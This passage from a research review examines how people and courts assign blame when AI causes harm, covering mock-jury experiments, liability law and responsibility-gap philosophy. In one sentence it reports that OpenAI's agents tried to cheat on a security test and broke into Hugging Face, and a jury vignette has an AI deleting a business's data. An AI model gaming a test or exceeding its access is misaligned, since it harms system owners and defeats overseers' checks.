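| Passenger in a fully automated car | 32.6 | 75.6 |
| Backup driver who should have stepped in | 70.2 | 59.5 |

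When the person has a duty to supervise, their blame more than doubles and the blame on the car or its maker falls by 16 points. A company could therefore benefit from keeping a human nominally in charge. But this backup driver had also made a mistake, so some of the extra blame may be fair. The company still gets a lot of blame, so the driver shields it only partly.

The loan experiments fit Elish's idea less well. Participants thought the employee had much more autonomy than the AI, so they did not knowingly hold a powerless employee responsible. But that belief may be wrong for some real jobs.

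SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a study by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee, written for a November 2026 conference. They interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management who had regularly used an AI system for at least three months. In some jobs, the AI assisted a professional who made the final decision. In some, it acted as a manager, setting schedules, and workers had to justify any departure from them. In others, it was an "arbiter" that made the decision itself, such as refusing a loan, and the worker had to explain the refusal to the customer.

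Lee and colleagues call the arbiter's effect an accountability–authority asymmetry because workers must answer for decisions they no longer control. One finance worker said they were "the person sitting in front of the customer". Workers wanted explanations they could pass on, including what an applicant could do differently. They also wanted a way to report circumstances the system couldn't detect, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency. According to SmarterArticles, a field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology by Anne-Sophie Mayer and colleagues found a similar duty to defend decisions that an AI had made.

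These workers' accounts show how someone could end up in a moral crumple zone, but the small sample, chosen for contrast, can't show how often that happens or how common the arbiter role is. Having to explain a refusal is also different from being blamed for it, and Lee and colleagues did not interview the customers or managers who might have blamed the workers. But if customers assume that a loan officer can overrule the AI, as participants in the loan experiments apparently did, they may blame officers for decisions those officers couldn't change. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the employee has no power to overrule the AI. If perceived autonomy explains the result for loan teams, the employee's extra responsibility should then shrink or disappear.

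### Why the results differ

The table sorts the results by the features that seem to explain most of the conflict between them. When one party clearly makes a mistake, that party gets the blame, whether it is human or machine. When both have erred or nobody knows who did, an AI tends to get less blame than a human would in its place. The features don't explain why a machine driving alone gets extra blame in one set of studies but not in another.

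| Situation | Who had control | Whose error was it? | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan team | Both, in unspecified roles | Unclear | AI or human teammate | Slider between the two | Larger share for the person with an AI teammate |
| Selfish split that an AI approved | The person, with the AI advising | The person's choice | Oneself or someone else | Rating of the person only | Milder judgment of oneself |
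| Shared car, one driver errs | Main driver, with a backup | Clear | Human or machine in the same role | Separate ratings | Blame for whoever erred |
| Shared car, both drivers err | Main driver, with a backup | Both | Human or machine in the same role | Separate ratings | Less for the machine, about the same for the human |
| Car that suddenly asks the driver to take over | The car, then the driver | The car failed and the driver didn't recover | Driver, car and manufacturer | Separate ratings | Mostly the driver |
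| Car with one driver | That driver | Clear | Human or machine driver | Rating of each driver | More for the machine in one set of studies, equal in another |
| Human and machine acting independently | Each over its own actions | Depends on who broke a norm | Human or machine | Blame for each | Blame follows the broken norm |
| Driver with an information aid | The driver | Not always an error | AI assistant or ordinary instrument | Responsibility of driver and aid | Some responsibility for the AI assistant, none for the instrument |

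## Where does blame go when the law cannot hold the AI responsible?

Participants in the loan experiments gave the AI a sizeable share of the responsibility, but a court could not. An AI system is not a legal person in American law, so nobody can sue it, and it owns nothing that could compensate a victim. An applicant who wants damages for an unfair refusal has to trace the mistake to a person or organisation.

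Lawmakers could allow AI to be held responsible, as they have with companies, which can own property and appear in court as defendants. The EU has considered a proposal to give autonomous AI and robots their own legal status. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) summarises the arguments. Supporters think this status would make it easier to compensate people harmed by machines. Opponents fear it would shield the humans who deserve to be liable, and point out that a machine has no money to compensate victims and can't suffer a punishment.

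### How a company can be liable for its AI

A victim can sue a deployer for negligence, but has to show that the deployer failed to take reasonable care, that the harm would not have happened otherwise and that it was foreseeable. A parole service that never checked its program's error rate might be negligent, but one that tested the program thoroughly might not be, even if the program then made a terrible mistake.

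Employers usually have to answer for their employees' wrongs at work, even if they were careful themselves. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Tin Trung Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total put the employer over the 60% threshold at which it could also have to pay the other defendants' shares. If courts treated an AI like an employee, they would add its fault to the deployer's in the same way. If they didn't, a company might reduce its liability by replacing staff with AI.

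Under strict product liability, a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. In 1944, the California judge Roger Traynor justified this by arguing that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Product liability mainly concerns companies that make or sell a product, so it fits a parole service that bought its AI less well than a deployer that built its own.

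A court can sometimes avoid asking whether the AI was at fault. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that the Regional Court of Munich had temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers through AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The AI had confused the publishers with disreputable companies. The court ruled that the summaries were Google's own content, which made Google directly responsible for them. This reasoning works best when the harm comes from what an AI tells people. An AI agent's decision to delete a customer's files is less obviously the company's own act.

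### A mock jury divides the fault

Jurors may still blame the AI, whatever its legal status. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on what jurors do with this blame when they learn that an AI can't legally be at fault. The 199 participants were US residents with at least a bachelor's degree, so they were more educated than a typical jury. Each judged two of four stories about generative AI:

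- Scammers clone a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and fake a kidnapping.
- A man with kidney problems follows a weight-loss plan that his friend got from an AI.
- An editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaks it.
- An AI deletes a business's data from a shared server.

Participants first learned to judge legal fault by the three conditions for negligence. In Phase 1, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, its deployer and the AI itself. In Phase 2, they learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault among the other three. In Phase 3, they learned how the law uses shares of fault to set what each party owes, then divided the fault again while an on-screen calculator showed those amounts. A fixed total suits this task better than it suits research on blame, because in a legal case somebody has to bear the whole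 loss.

In Phase 1, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The AI received fault in about 40% of judgments of the leaked manuscript and 37% of judgments of the lost data, but in only 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the manuscript and data stories so that the deployer also contributed to the harm. These stories also differed in that the AI itself leaked or deleted something, while in the others a person used what it had produced. Participants may therefore have been reacting to what the AI did rather than to the deployer's part in the harm.

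Their explanations also differed on how independent the AI was. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no separate fault in the company. Another gave it 35% but thought it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. Listing the AI in the survey as a possible party at fault may have encouraged both kinds of answer.

### Did perceived mind matter?

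People who saw more of a mind in AI gave it hardly more of the blame. The share of fault they assigned to the AI correlated at 0.12 with perceived agency (margin of error −0.02 to 0.25) and at 0.11 with perceived experience (−0.04 to 0.26). These ranges are consistent with a weak link or none, but not with a moderate one.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Joo's first study, in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI gave it more responsibility. Joo asked about the AI in each story, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems that participants used in daily life. Someone who sees no mind in ChatGPT might still see one in a fictional agent that deletes files on its own. The mind ratings also had weaknesses. Two-thirds of participants gave AI a zero on both questions about experience, which left little variation to correlate with anything, and the two agency questions did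 not measure agency very consistently. The result is some evidence that general beliefs about AI minds don't affect verdicts, but weaker evidence that the apparent mind of a particular AI makes no difference.

### How blame leaks to users and victims

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when blame moves from the AI to the user or the victim instead of to the deployer. They illustrate it with a juror who judged the leaked manuscript. The table compares this juror's answers with two benchmarks for what could have happened to the AI's 15%.

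| Division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror's answer in Phase 1 | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Benchmark: deployer takes all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | none |
| Benchmark: every share grows in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | none |
| Juror's answer in Phase 2 | 25% | 30% | 45% | none |

If the deployer had taken the AI's whole share, the victim would have stayed at 10% and the user at 35%. Instead, the victim's share rose by 15 points and the user's by 10, so the leakage is 25 points. That is more than the AI's original share because the juror also reduced the deployer's share by 10 points.

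The proportional benchmark divides each party's original share by 0.85, the part of the fault that did not belong to the AI, which keeps the ratio between the three parties' shares the same. By this benchmark, the victim's share is about 13 points too high, the user's about 4 points too high and the deployer's about 17 points too low.

Suppose the author had lost $100,000 in a state that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault and makes each defendant pay only for its own. Under the juror's final answer, the author would be due $75,000, with $30,000 from the deployer and $45,000 from the user. If the deployer had taken all of the AI's share, the author would have been due $90,000, including $55,000 from the deployer. The difference is larger if the user is an editor with no savings, because the author may then collect only the deployer's part.

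Nguyen and colleagues found leakage in 73% of the judgments that blamed the AI when their benchmark gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, and in 27% when it divided that share proportionally. Another juror's answers show why the figures differ so much. Starting from the same four numbers, this juror ended with 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user, explaining that the people and the company should share the AI's responsibility. That counts as leakage if the deployer should have taken all 15 of the AI's points, but it almost exactly matches the proportional benchmark. The 73% therefore includes many people who may have had no wish to favour the deployer and just scaled up their earlier answers.

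The relevant figure depends on what the law should do with the AI's share. If an AI is like an employee, the deployer should take the whole share, and the relevant figure is 73%. If the AI is more like a bankrupt defendant, whose unpaid share American courts usually divide among the others in proportion to their fault, the relevant figure is 27%.

Even the 27% doesn't show that jurors favoured deployers on average, because some jurors shifted fault toward the deployer. A third juror who began with the same numbers gave the deployer 55%, about 8 points more than its proportional share. In about a quarter of the judgments that blamed the AI, neither the user nor the victim was given noticeably more fault.

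The stories may also have made victims easy to blame, because Nguyen and colleagues portrayed every victim as partly careless. The man in charge of the lost data, for example, had ignored two emails advising him to make backups. Victims who had done nothing wrong might receive less of the blame that would otherwise go to the AI. Participants also learned that the AI could not be at fault, but not that a company might be liable for it. A judge who explained employer-style liability to a real jury might prevent much of this shift in blame, though the experiment didn't test this.

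### Ranking the parties with the path model

The experiment also tested whether the path model of blame predicts how jurors divide legal fault. Before dividing fault, participants answered yes-or-no questions about each party, based on the model's steps. Nguyen and colleagues used the answers to rank the victim, deployer and user. A party that had not caused the harm ranked lowest. Parties that had caused it by accident ranked above that, higher if they had either a duty to prevent it or the ability to do so, and higher still if they had both. A party that had caused the harm on purpose ranked highest.

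The ranks predicted which party would get more fault but not how much. When two parties had both caused the harm by accident and one ranked higher, that party received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of Phase 2 comparisons, against 58% expected if each juror's three shares were shuffled at random. Parties with identical answers received shares within 10 points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, not much above the 27% expected from shuffling.

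That failure is understandable, because a yes-or-no answer can't record how hard the loss was to prevent. The victim and the deployer may both have been able to prevent it, but one may have needed to read an email and the other to redesign a product. The successful prediction calls for some caution, because participants had just answered questions about duty and ability, which may have led them to divide the fault accordingly. Since the ranking left out the AI, it doesn't show whether the path model works for machines.

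### Do liability rules change the verdict?

Many American states have rules with a threshold at which a small change in a party's share of fault makes a large difference to who pays. A juror who wants the victim compensated might therefore adjust the shares of fault to get that result. In Phase 3, Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants one of four such rules and a comparison group only rules without a threshold. The last column below shows how much more often participants who learned each rule ended on the side of its threshold that helped the victim.

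| Rule | Effect of the threshold | Difference in percentage points (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | A deployer with any fault can have to pay the user's share too | 0.6 (−6.4 to 7.5) |
| Joint and several liability above 51% | The same, but only if the deployer has at least 51% of the fault | 6.8 (−1.3 to 14.9) |
| Contributory negligence | A victim with any fault gets nothing | 2.2 (−2.3 to 6.6) |
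| Modified comparative negligence | A victim with at least 50% of the fault gets nothing | 4.7 (−3.0 to 12.5) |

No single rule had a reliable effect. Combining all four gives an increase of 3.9 points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6, so the rules probably changed a few verdicts. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's compensation. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, the level at which it could have to pay everything. None of the jurors who crossed a threshold and explained their answers mentioned the money. The juror who chose 51% assumed that the deployer had assured the editor that the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the story.

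Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users that are careless with generative AI. Victims could then collect their full compensation from the company that deployed the AI, even if a jury had shifted some of the AI's blame to a user who couldn't pay. This rule would not help when the blame had shifted only to the victim, as it did in 24% of the judgments that blamed the AI.

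One objection to this proposal is that jurors might assign a little fault to a blameless company so that it has to pay everyone's share. The experiment suggests this would be rare. Participants assigned the deployer no fault in 58 judgments before they learned about ordinary joint and several liability, and they changed only two of those to give it some fault afterwards. But the experiment never mentioned whether the user could afford to pay, and a user's inability to pay is the main reason a sympathetic juror would want to involve the company. Real jurors may guess that an AI company has more money than an editor, and they know that a real person will go without compensation if the user can't pay.

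### Wanting to punish a machine

Compensation may not satisfy people who also want to see the wrongdoer punished. In a study published a year before ChatGPT's release, Lima and colleagues asked 3,315 US residents about harm caused by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war, and repeated the study with a representative sample of 244. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done (0.54), so people can want to punish a machine without seeing much of a mind in it.

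They also doubted that punishment would work. On a scale from −2 to 2, they disagreed that punishing a machine would deter it from future offences (−0.75) or achieve retribution (−0.89). They agreed only that a machine could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55), but those who believed this most strongly were no keener to punish. They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need in order to pay damages.

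The gap between humans and machines may be partly due to the order of the questions. People who judged a machine first had to consider whether punishing it would achieve anything, while those who judged a human went straight to the story. Thinking about the futility of punishment may have made the first group more lenient, yet they still wanted some punishment.

*We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports on more recent experiments in which more than 6,000 participants in total gave up some of their own money to punish unfair treatment. They retaliated against algorithms as often as against humans. The original paper appears to be *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026), which describes a pilot study and four main studies. In the first main study, people felt less satisfied that justice had been done after punishing a machine than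 after punishing a human. Later studies replicated only some of these findings, so a machine can sometimes be a satisfying target.

Earlier research found a greater difference between humans and machines. *Perceived Justice and Reactions to Coercive Computers* (Shank, 2012) found in a laboratory experiment with 121 people that they retaliated less against a coercive computer than against a coercive human. People may have become readier to treat computers as wrongdoers since then, but the experiments also involved different kinds of mistreatment. Shank measured how often people retaliated, while Lima and colleagues measured something closer to how much punishment people think is deserved.

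Perceiving a mind in a machine might affect both how much people want to punish it and how satisfying they find the punishment. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination*, Xu, Yu and Peng (2022) found in six experiments that people wanted less punishment for a discriminating algorithm than for a discriminating human. They attribute this to algorithms seeming to lack free will. People wanted more punishment when the algorithm seemed more human. According to Dolan, people also felt more strongly that justice had been done when the punished machine sounded hurt or promised to make fairer offers. Punishment may therefore be more satisfying when the machine seems able to feel, while a promise to improve may work because it shows that the machine understood why it was punished.

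People also have reasons to punish a machine that don't depend on its mind. PsyPost's *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives* describes research suggesting that people can show others they are trustworthy by punishing bots that don't cooperate. Some punishment may also be aimed at the company that owns the machine, since the owner pays for any damage. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, people vandalised other self-driving cars, which *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) gives as an extreme example of how the public reacts to harm by machines.

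Dolan suggests that organisations may need AI systems that can communicate accountability when they do harm. That could calm people, but a company could also spend almost nothing to program its system to sound sorry, and someone who feels that justice has been done may be less inclined to demand compensation.

Criminal law is harder to apply to an AI than the rules on compensation are, because it usually requires a guilty mind. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, considers cases in which an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody can identify a human criminal behind it. It makes a theoretical case for convicting the AI by comparing it to corporations, which can already commit crimes, and by pointing to offences that require no guilty mind. Lima and colleagues' participants might welcome such a conviction, but by their own account it would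 neither deter the AI nor give them retribution.

### Who pays under the newest rules

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reports that two new laws put liability on companies without treating the AI as a party. The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, classes software, including AI, as a product. Companies will be strictly liable for defects in AI products released from 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, a victim can claim full compensation from any one of them. No American state has passed a strict liability law for AI products.

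Colorado's law, which lawmakers passed in May 2026 to replace the state's earlier AI Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In discrimination cases about important decisions that an automated system has materially influenced, courts will divide the fault between the system's developer and its deployer, with no share for the AI. Unlike strict liability, this requires courts to compare the companies' conduct. In a case like the parole program that discriminates by race, the company that built the program and the service that used it could each argue that the other was more to blame.

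The EU's approach is closer to what the public seems to want, since later research by Lima and colleagues found that people expect developers to pay more than users. It also leaves less room for blame to shift to another company, because the victim doesn't have to collect a separate share from each one. But both laws assume there is a company to sue.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a response to this problem from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain suggest classifying AI systems as medieval English law classified animals, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone owns them. A city's chatbot that gives bad legal advice is like a small pet dog, and the agency or company behind it should correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. An AI that ranks emergency patients is like a dangerous dog,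 which needs stricter rules but still has an owner. An open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed is like a fox, because no single organisation controls every version.

The hardest case is a "wolf", meaning a dangerous system that nobody controls, such as a network of AI agents that earn their own money and create more agents. Farrar compares this to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents had an identifiable developer whom a victim could have sued. A wolf would have no deployer to take the AI's share of the fault, so the victim might have to bear the whole loss.

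## Do these findings show a responsibility gap?

If an AI with no owner harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. Some philosophers think that even AI systems with owners can create a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible but no one fittingly is. Experiments can't settle whether these philosophers are right, because they measure whom people blame, not who deserves blame. But they can show whether people blame those who couldn't have prevented the harm.

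A lending case helps to compare the arguments. A bank buys a lending program from a software company. The program keeps learning from which customers repay, and after some months it starts giving lower scores to people who have recently moved house. It refuses a mortgage to a nurse who moves often for work and would have repaid it, and she loses the house she wanted. Nobody at the software company wrote this rule, nobody at the bank has noticed it, and the loan officer who tells her can't overrule the program.

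### Why learning machines might leave nobody responsible

The classic version of the argument comes from Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the manufacturer or the operator usually meets this condition.
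3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict or control it well enough to meet the condition.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. Therefore, when a learning machine does harm, sometimes nobody is responsible.

Matthias illustrates the second premise with a candle. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns down their house is responsible, because people know what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

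The third premise depends on how programming has changed. Programmers who write every line of a program can find and correct any mistake in it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to judge it by testing it. If it also learns by trial and error while in use, it keeps changing after the tests and has to make some errors in order to learn. Matthias imagines an office tower whose lifts learn from the building's traffic. One lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since the sale.

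Matthias says little to defend the fourth premise, because he is mainly interested in the humans. If all four premises are true, nobody is responsible for the nurse's refusal.

The argument is weakest in what it counts as foresight. The bank couldn't have predicted this refusal, but it could have predicted that the program would refuse some people unfairly. Matthias thinks this kind of statistical knowledge doesn't help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't rule out errors. But people are often responsible for taking risks without knowing whom they will hurt. A driver who speeds through a village is at fault for hitting a child, even though he couldn't have predicted which child. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings.

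That leaves a gap only where the company and the bank took reasonable care and the program did harm anyway. Society already copes with accidents that are nobody's fault, as Matthias acknowledges, partly by sharing the cost through insurance and taxes. The nurse's case may seem different because a refusal looks like a decision about her, and people expect someone to have made it.

Matthias also assumes that society can't do without machines that learn in use. This may be true of lifts that have to adapt to a week-long conference on one floor, but a bank could stop its program from learning between updates and check each new version for unfair rules. Such checks may be more feasible than they were in 2004. *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies* (Fernando, 2026) describes how Anthropic found activity inside its model Claude that is tied to the concept of fear and increases as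 users mention larger doses of Tylenol. A developer that can find such a concept inside a model may also be able to find a rule about moving house.

### Killer robots and the wish to punish

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and in any case they can't control what an autonomous system chooses, just as parents can't control grown children. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands off target, but this reasoning applies less clearly to a weapon that chooses its own targets. He argues that the machine can't be responsible because nobody can punish it.

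Sparrow thinks that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons. Matthias wants morality and law to adapt to learning machines. Sparrow thinks requiring a human to approve every strike would avoid the problem for now, but he expects combat to become too fast for that. He also doubts whether a pilot who relies on an AI to identify targets is responsible when the AI gets one wrong. A loan officer who approves a program's recommendations could be in a similar position.

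The rest of Sparrow's argument is harder to apply to the bank. It depends on the machine being so autonomous that its choices are its own, and the lending program pursues a goal that the bank set. But Sparrow also argues that relatives of the dead are entitled to know why the deaths happened and who is responsible, and the nurse could reasonably want a similar answer.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could accept responsibility in advance, in return for the prestige of a high office. A bank executive might agree to answer for every refusal the program makes. This would give the nurse someone to complain to and the executive a strong reason to check the program. But a person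 can agree to answer for a harm without being at fault for it, so this solution works better for providing explanations and compensation than for assigning blame.

Even if the executive apologises and the bank pays, the nurse may want someone punished. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) argues that people naturally look for a culpable wrongdoer when they are harmed, and that robots will cause more harm as they do more. But a robot lacks the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment, and its makers may not have intended the harm or been reckless. Responsibility may also be divided among so many team members that none deserves a punishment as serious as the harm. People then want to punish someone but have no fitting target, which Danaher calls a retribution gap.

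Danaher thinks a retribution gap is harder to close than a compensation gap, which strict liability or insurance could fill. He also doesn't think ordinary carelessness is enough to deserve punishment. So if the bank had just forgotten a routine check, it could be at fault and owe the nurse money, but there would still be a retribution gap.

People might satisfy their wish to punish someone by punishing the machine. In experiments, people sometimes felt that punishing a machine had achieved justice. Danaher replies that they would be tricking themselves into thinking the machine deserved it. He also warns that companies might avoid blame by designing robots to attract it.

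One objection is that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it, so there is no gap. Danaher accepts that nobody is escaping deserved punishment, but he thinks the frustrated wish to punish still matters because it could lead people to find a scapegoat. In the lending case, the obvious candidate is the loan officer.

### Four gaps, or too many people responsible?

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that Matthias identified only one of four gaps. In the lending case, they would be:

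- a culpability gap, if nobody can fairly take the blame for the refusal
- a moral accountability gap, if the loan officer can't explain her own part in the decision because she doesn't understand the program
- a public accountability gap, if the lender is a public body and citizens can't find out how it decides
- an active responsibility gap, if the developers and managers don't realise that they ought to prevent such errors, or lack the means or motivation to do so

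These gaps need different remedies. A tool that explained refusals would help the officer, whose position is like that of the finance workers who had to defend an AI's decisions to customers. But it wouldn't make anyone culpable. Giving a manager at the bank the job of looking for unfair rules would reduce the active responsibility gap. It might also reduce the culpability gap, because a manager who then failed to look would be at fault.

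In contrast, Maximilian Kiener argues that harm by AI involves an abundance of responsibility, in which many people are responsible and the difficulty is dealing with them all. The software company chose to let the program keep learning, the bank chose not to review the program's refusals, and a regulator may have allowed both. To the nurse, this could feel just like a gap, since each party can point to the others. But the solution is different, because the law needs a way to divide responsibility among them or to make one of them pay the full damages, as joint and several liability does.

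### Is there a gap at all?

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can include AI systems. People can ask a system for reasons, object to what it did and correct it, as the bank could with its program. Someone who believes there is a gap could answer that retraining the program is more like repairing a lift than holding someone responsible, because the program would stop penalising people for moving house without understanding that it had treated the nurse unfairly.

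*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons is incoherent. The objection is somewhat persuasive, because a machine that makes real decisions should presumably be responsible for them, and one that doesn't is only a tool. But Sparrow expects such machines to fall between these two cases. Young children seem to be in a similar position, since they make choices without being fully responsible for them.

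Peter Königs asks gap theorists to explain exactly when a gap occurs and why it would be bad. It is hard to say when one occurs in the lending case, because the gap disappears as soon as someone turns out to have skipped a sensible check. As for why a gap would be bad, Sparrow thinks victims deserve the respect of having someone answer to them, and Danaher fears scapegoating. Neither answer shows that a gap is worse than the alternatives. If the program treats applicants more fairly overall than loan officers did, the bank might be right to use it even if nobody is to blame for some of its mistakes.

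### Where blame goes in practice

Suppose everyone in a survey blamed the software company for the nurse's refusal. Matthias could reply that they were wrong, because the company lacked control. Ratings of who could have foreseen the harm wouldn't show who was right either, since they may just reflect whom people already blame.

Many of the experiments also couldn't have found a gap. Participants who have to divide 100% of the responsibility, or move a slider between two team members, can't answer that nobody is responsible. Separate ratings allow that answer, because people can give every party a low score. In Joo's experiment on the vaccine list, however, people rated the programmer, the company and the government as all highly at fault, which looks more like Kiener's abundance of responsibility than Matthias's gap.

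The stories don't test Matthias's argument fairly, because they rarely make clear that everyone took reasonable care. A better experiment would describe a software company and a bank that took every sensible precaution, and let participants answer that nobody was at fault. If participants still blamed the bank, they would seem to reject Matthias's first premise, or to doubt that anyone can take enough care with such a program.

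The existing experiments are better evidence of a practical problem, which is that people blame the wrong person. Some mock jurors who learned that an AI couldn't legally be at fault moved the AI's share of the blame to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. Participants in the loan-team studies gave a person a larger share of responsibility when the teammate was an AI, and they assumed that this person had most of the autonomy. They would probably blame the loan officer in the nurse's case too, even though the officer couldn't change the decision, but none of those studies described an officer without that power.

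This practical problem can arise even if Matthias is wrong. The officer might take the blame when the software company is plainly at fault for careless testing. People would then have failed to hold the company responsible, though it would be fitting to do so.

### Do claims about AI minds protect companies?

Some critics of the AI industry worry that companies will use talk of AI minds to avoid responsibility. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, calls blaming technology for human decisions "moral outsourcing," according to the podcast Future Around & Find Out. If the bank tells the nurse that the AI refused her, it draws attention away from its own decision to buy the program and let it decide.

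Other critics worry more about the law. Fernando, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, fears that claims of consciousness could become "the ultimate shield against scrutiny, liability, and competition". In his view, people who believe an AI is conscious may start to care about its welfare and then want it to have legal personhood and rights. These would protect the models and computers that companies control. If an AI had legal personhood, a company might also compare it to an employee who acted outside the job, since employers often aren't liable for such acts.

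In *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue that no test can settle whether an AI is conscious, and that society should choose not to treat it as conscious to preserve human rights and dignity. They accuse people in the tech industry of promoting concern for AI as a calculated way to gain protection for it and deflect blame for wrongdoing onto it. Their main example is Elon Musk's support for Anthropic's ban on abusive behaviour towards its models. His support shows that some tech leaders are interested in AI welfare, but not that they plan to use AI welfare to escape liability.

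A commentary in Fortune (2025) expresses the opposite suspicion. It criticises Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, for declaring that AI will never be conscious, arguing that this leaves companies not accountable for anything. Both suspicions could be right because they concern different duties. A company avoids any duties to its AI by denying that the AI is conscious, but claiming that it is conscious might make it easier to avoid duties to people who are harmed.

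There is only weak evidence that talk of AI minds protects companies from public blame. Joo found that a humanlike AI reduced the company's blame only when the shares of blame had to total 100%. But a company campaign to convince people that its product is conscious might have a larger effect than giving an AI a name and hobbies.

Experiments on public opinion can't show what courts or lawmakers will do. California has already passed a law that bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously, and the EU's new liability rules treat AI as a product.

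Legal personhood also doesn't have to depend on consciousness. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies grant to solve practical problems and can split up. Leibo and most of his colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in who is held responsible for AI. Under their approach, a lending program might have a duty to compensate applicants from a fund without having any rights of its own. This would help the nurse if the bank had to put enough money in the fund. But if the bank could put in very little and owe nothing more, the arrangement would protect the bank even if nobody believed the program had a mind.

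### Using blame to find out what went wrong

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) want institutions to learn from people's tendency to blame AI. They agree that an AI can't be responsible, because responsibility requires intention, moral understanding and a capacity for repair. But they argue that people's reasons for blaming an AI can reveal what failed and which humans to investigate. They distinguish three kinds of complaint, shown here with examples from the lending case.

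| Complaint | Likely failure | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The system is too hard to understand | The nurse can't find out why the program refused her |
| Diminished control | The system has taken over too much of a human's authority | The officer says the program wouldn't let her approve the loan |
| Condemnation | The system has broken a shared moral or safety norm | A newspaper objects to penalising nurses for moving |

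Killoran and Park connect these complaints to existing law. The nurse's complaint might lead an investigator to ask whether the software company should have built in explanations, which could matter for product liability. The officer's complaint points to the bank's decision to rely so heavily on the program, which could matter for negligence.

Their main example is a lawsuit that families of deceased patients brought against the US insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved. They also allege that the company knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate but kept using it because it expected fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made all the decisions. If the allegations are true, there is no responsibility gap, because the company knew about the errors and could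 have stopped using the algorithm.

The article is an opinion piece, and it doesn't test whether the three kinds of complaint lead investigators to the real failure. In earlier experiments, people blamed a machine more when it was called a robot, even when the accident was the same, so more blame doesn't always mean a worse failure. Many people also never complain. If fewer than 1% of patients appeal, an insurer or regulator that learns only from complaints will miss most of the mistakes. An applicant who doesn't know that a program refused her can't blame it. To find those cases, someone would have to check a sample of unchallenged refusals.

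## Would more acceptance make an AI's moral decisions legitimate?

A decision-maker has perceived legitimacy when people regard it as entitled to decide, and normative legitimacy when it really is entitled to. A program that the public accepts may therefore still lack normative legitimacy. If few people challenge the program's decisions, the organisation that uses it may conclude that the public accepts it, whether or not the public does.

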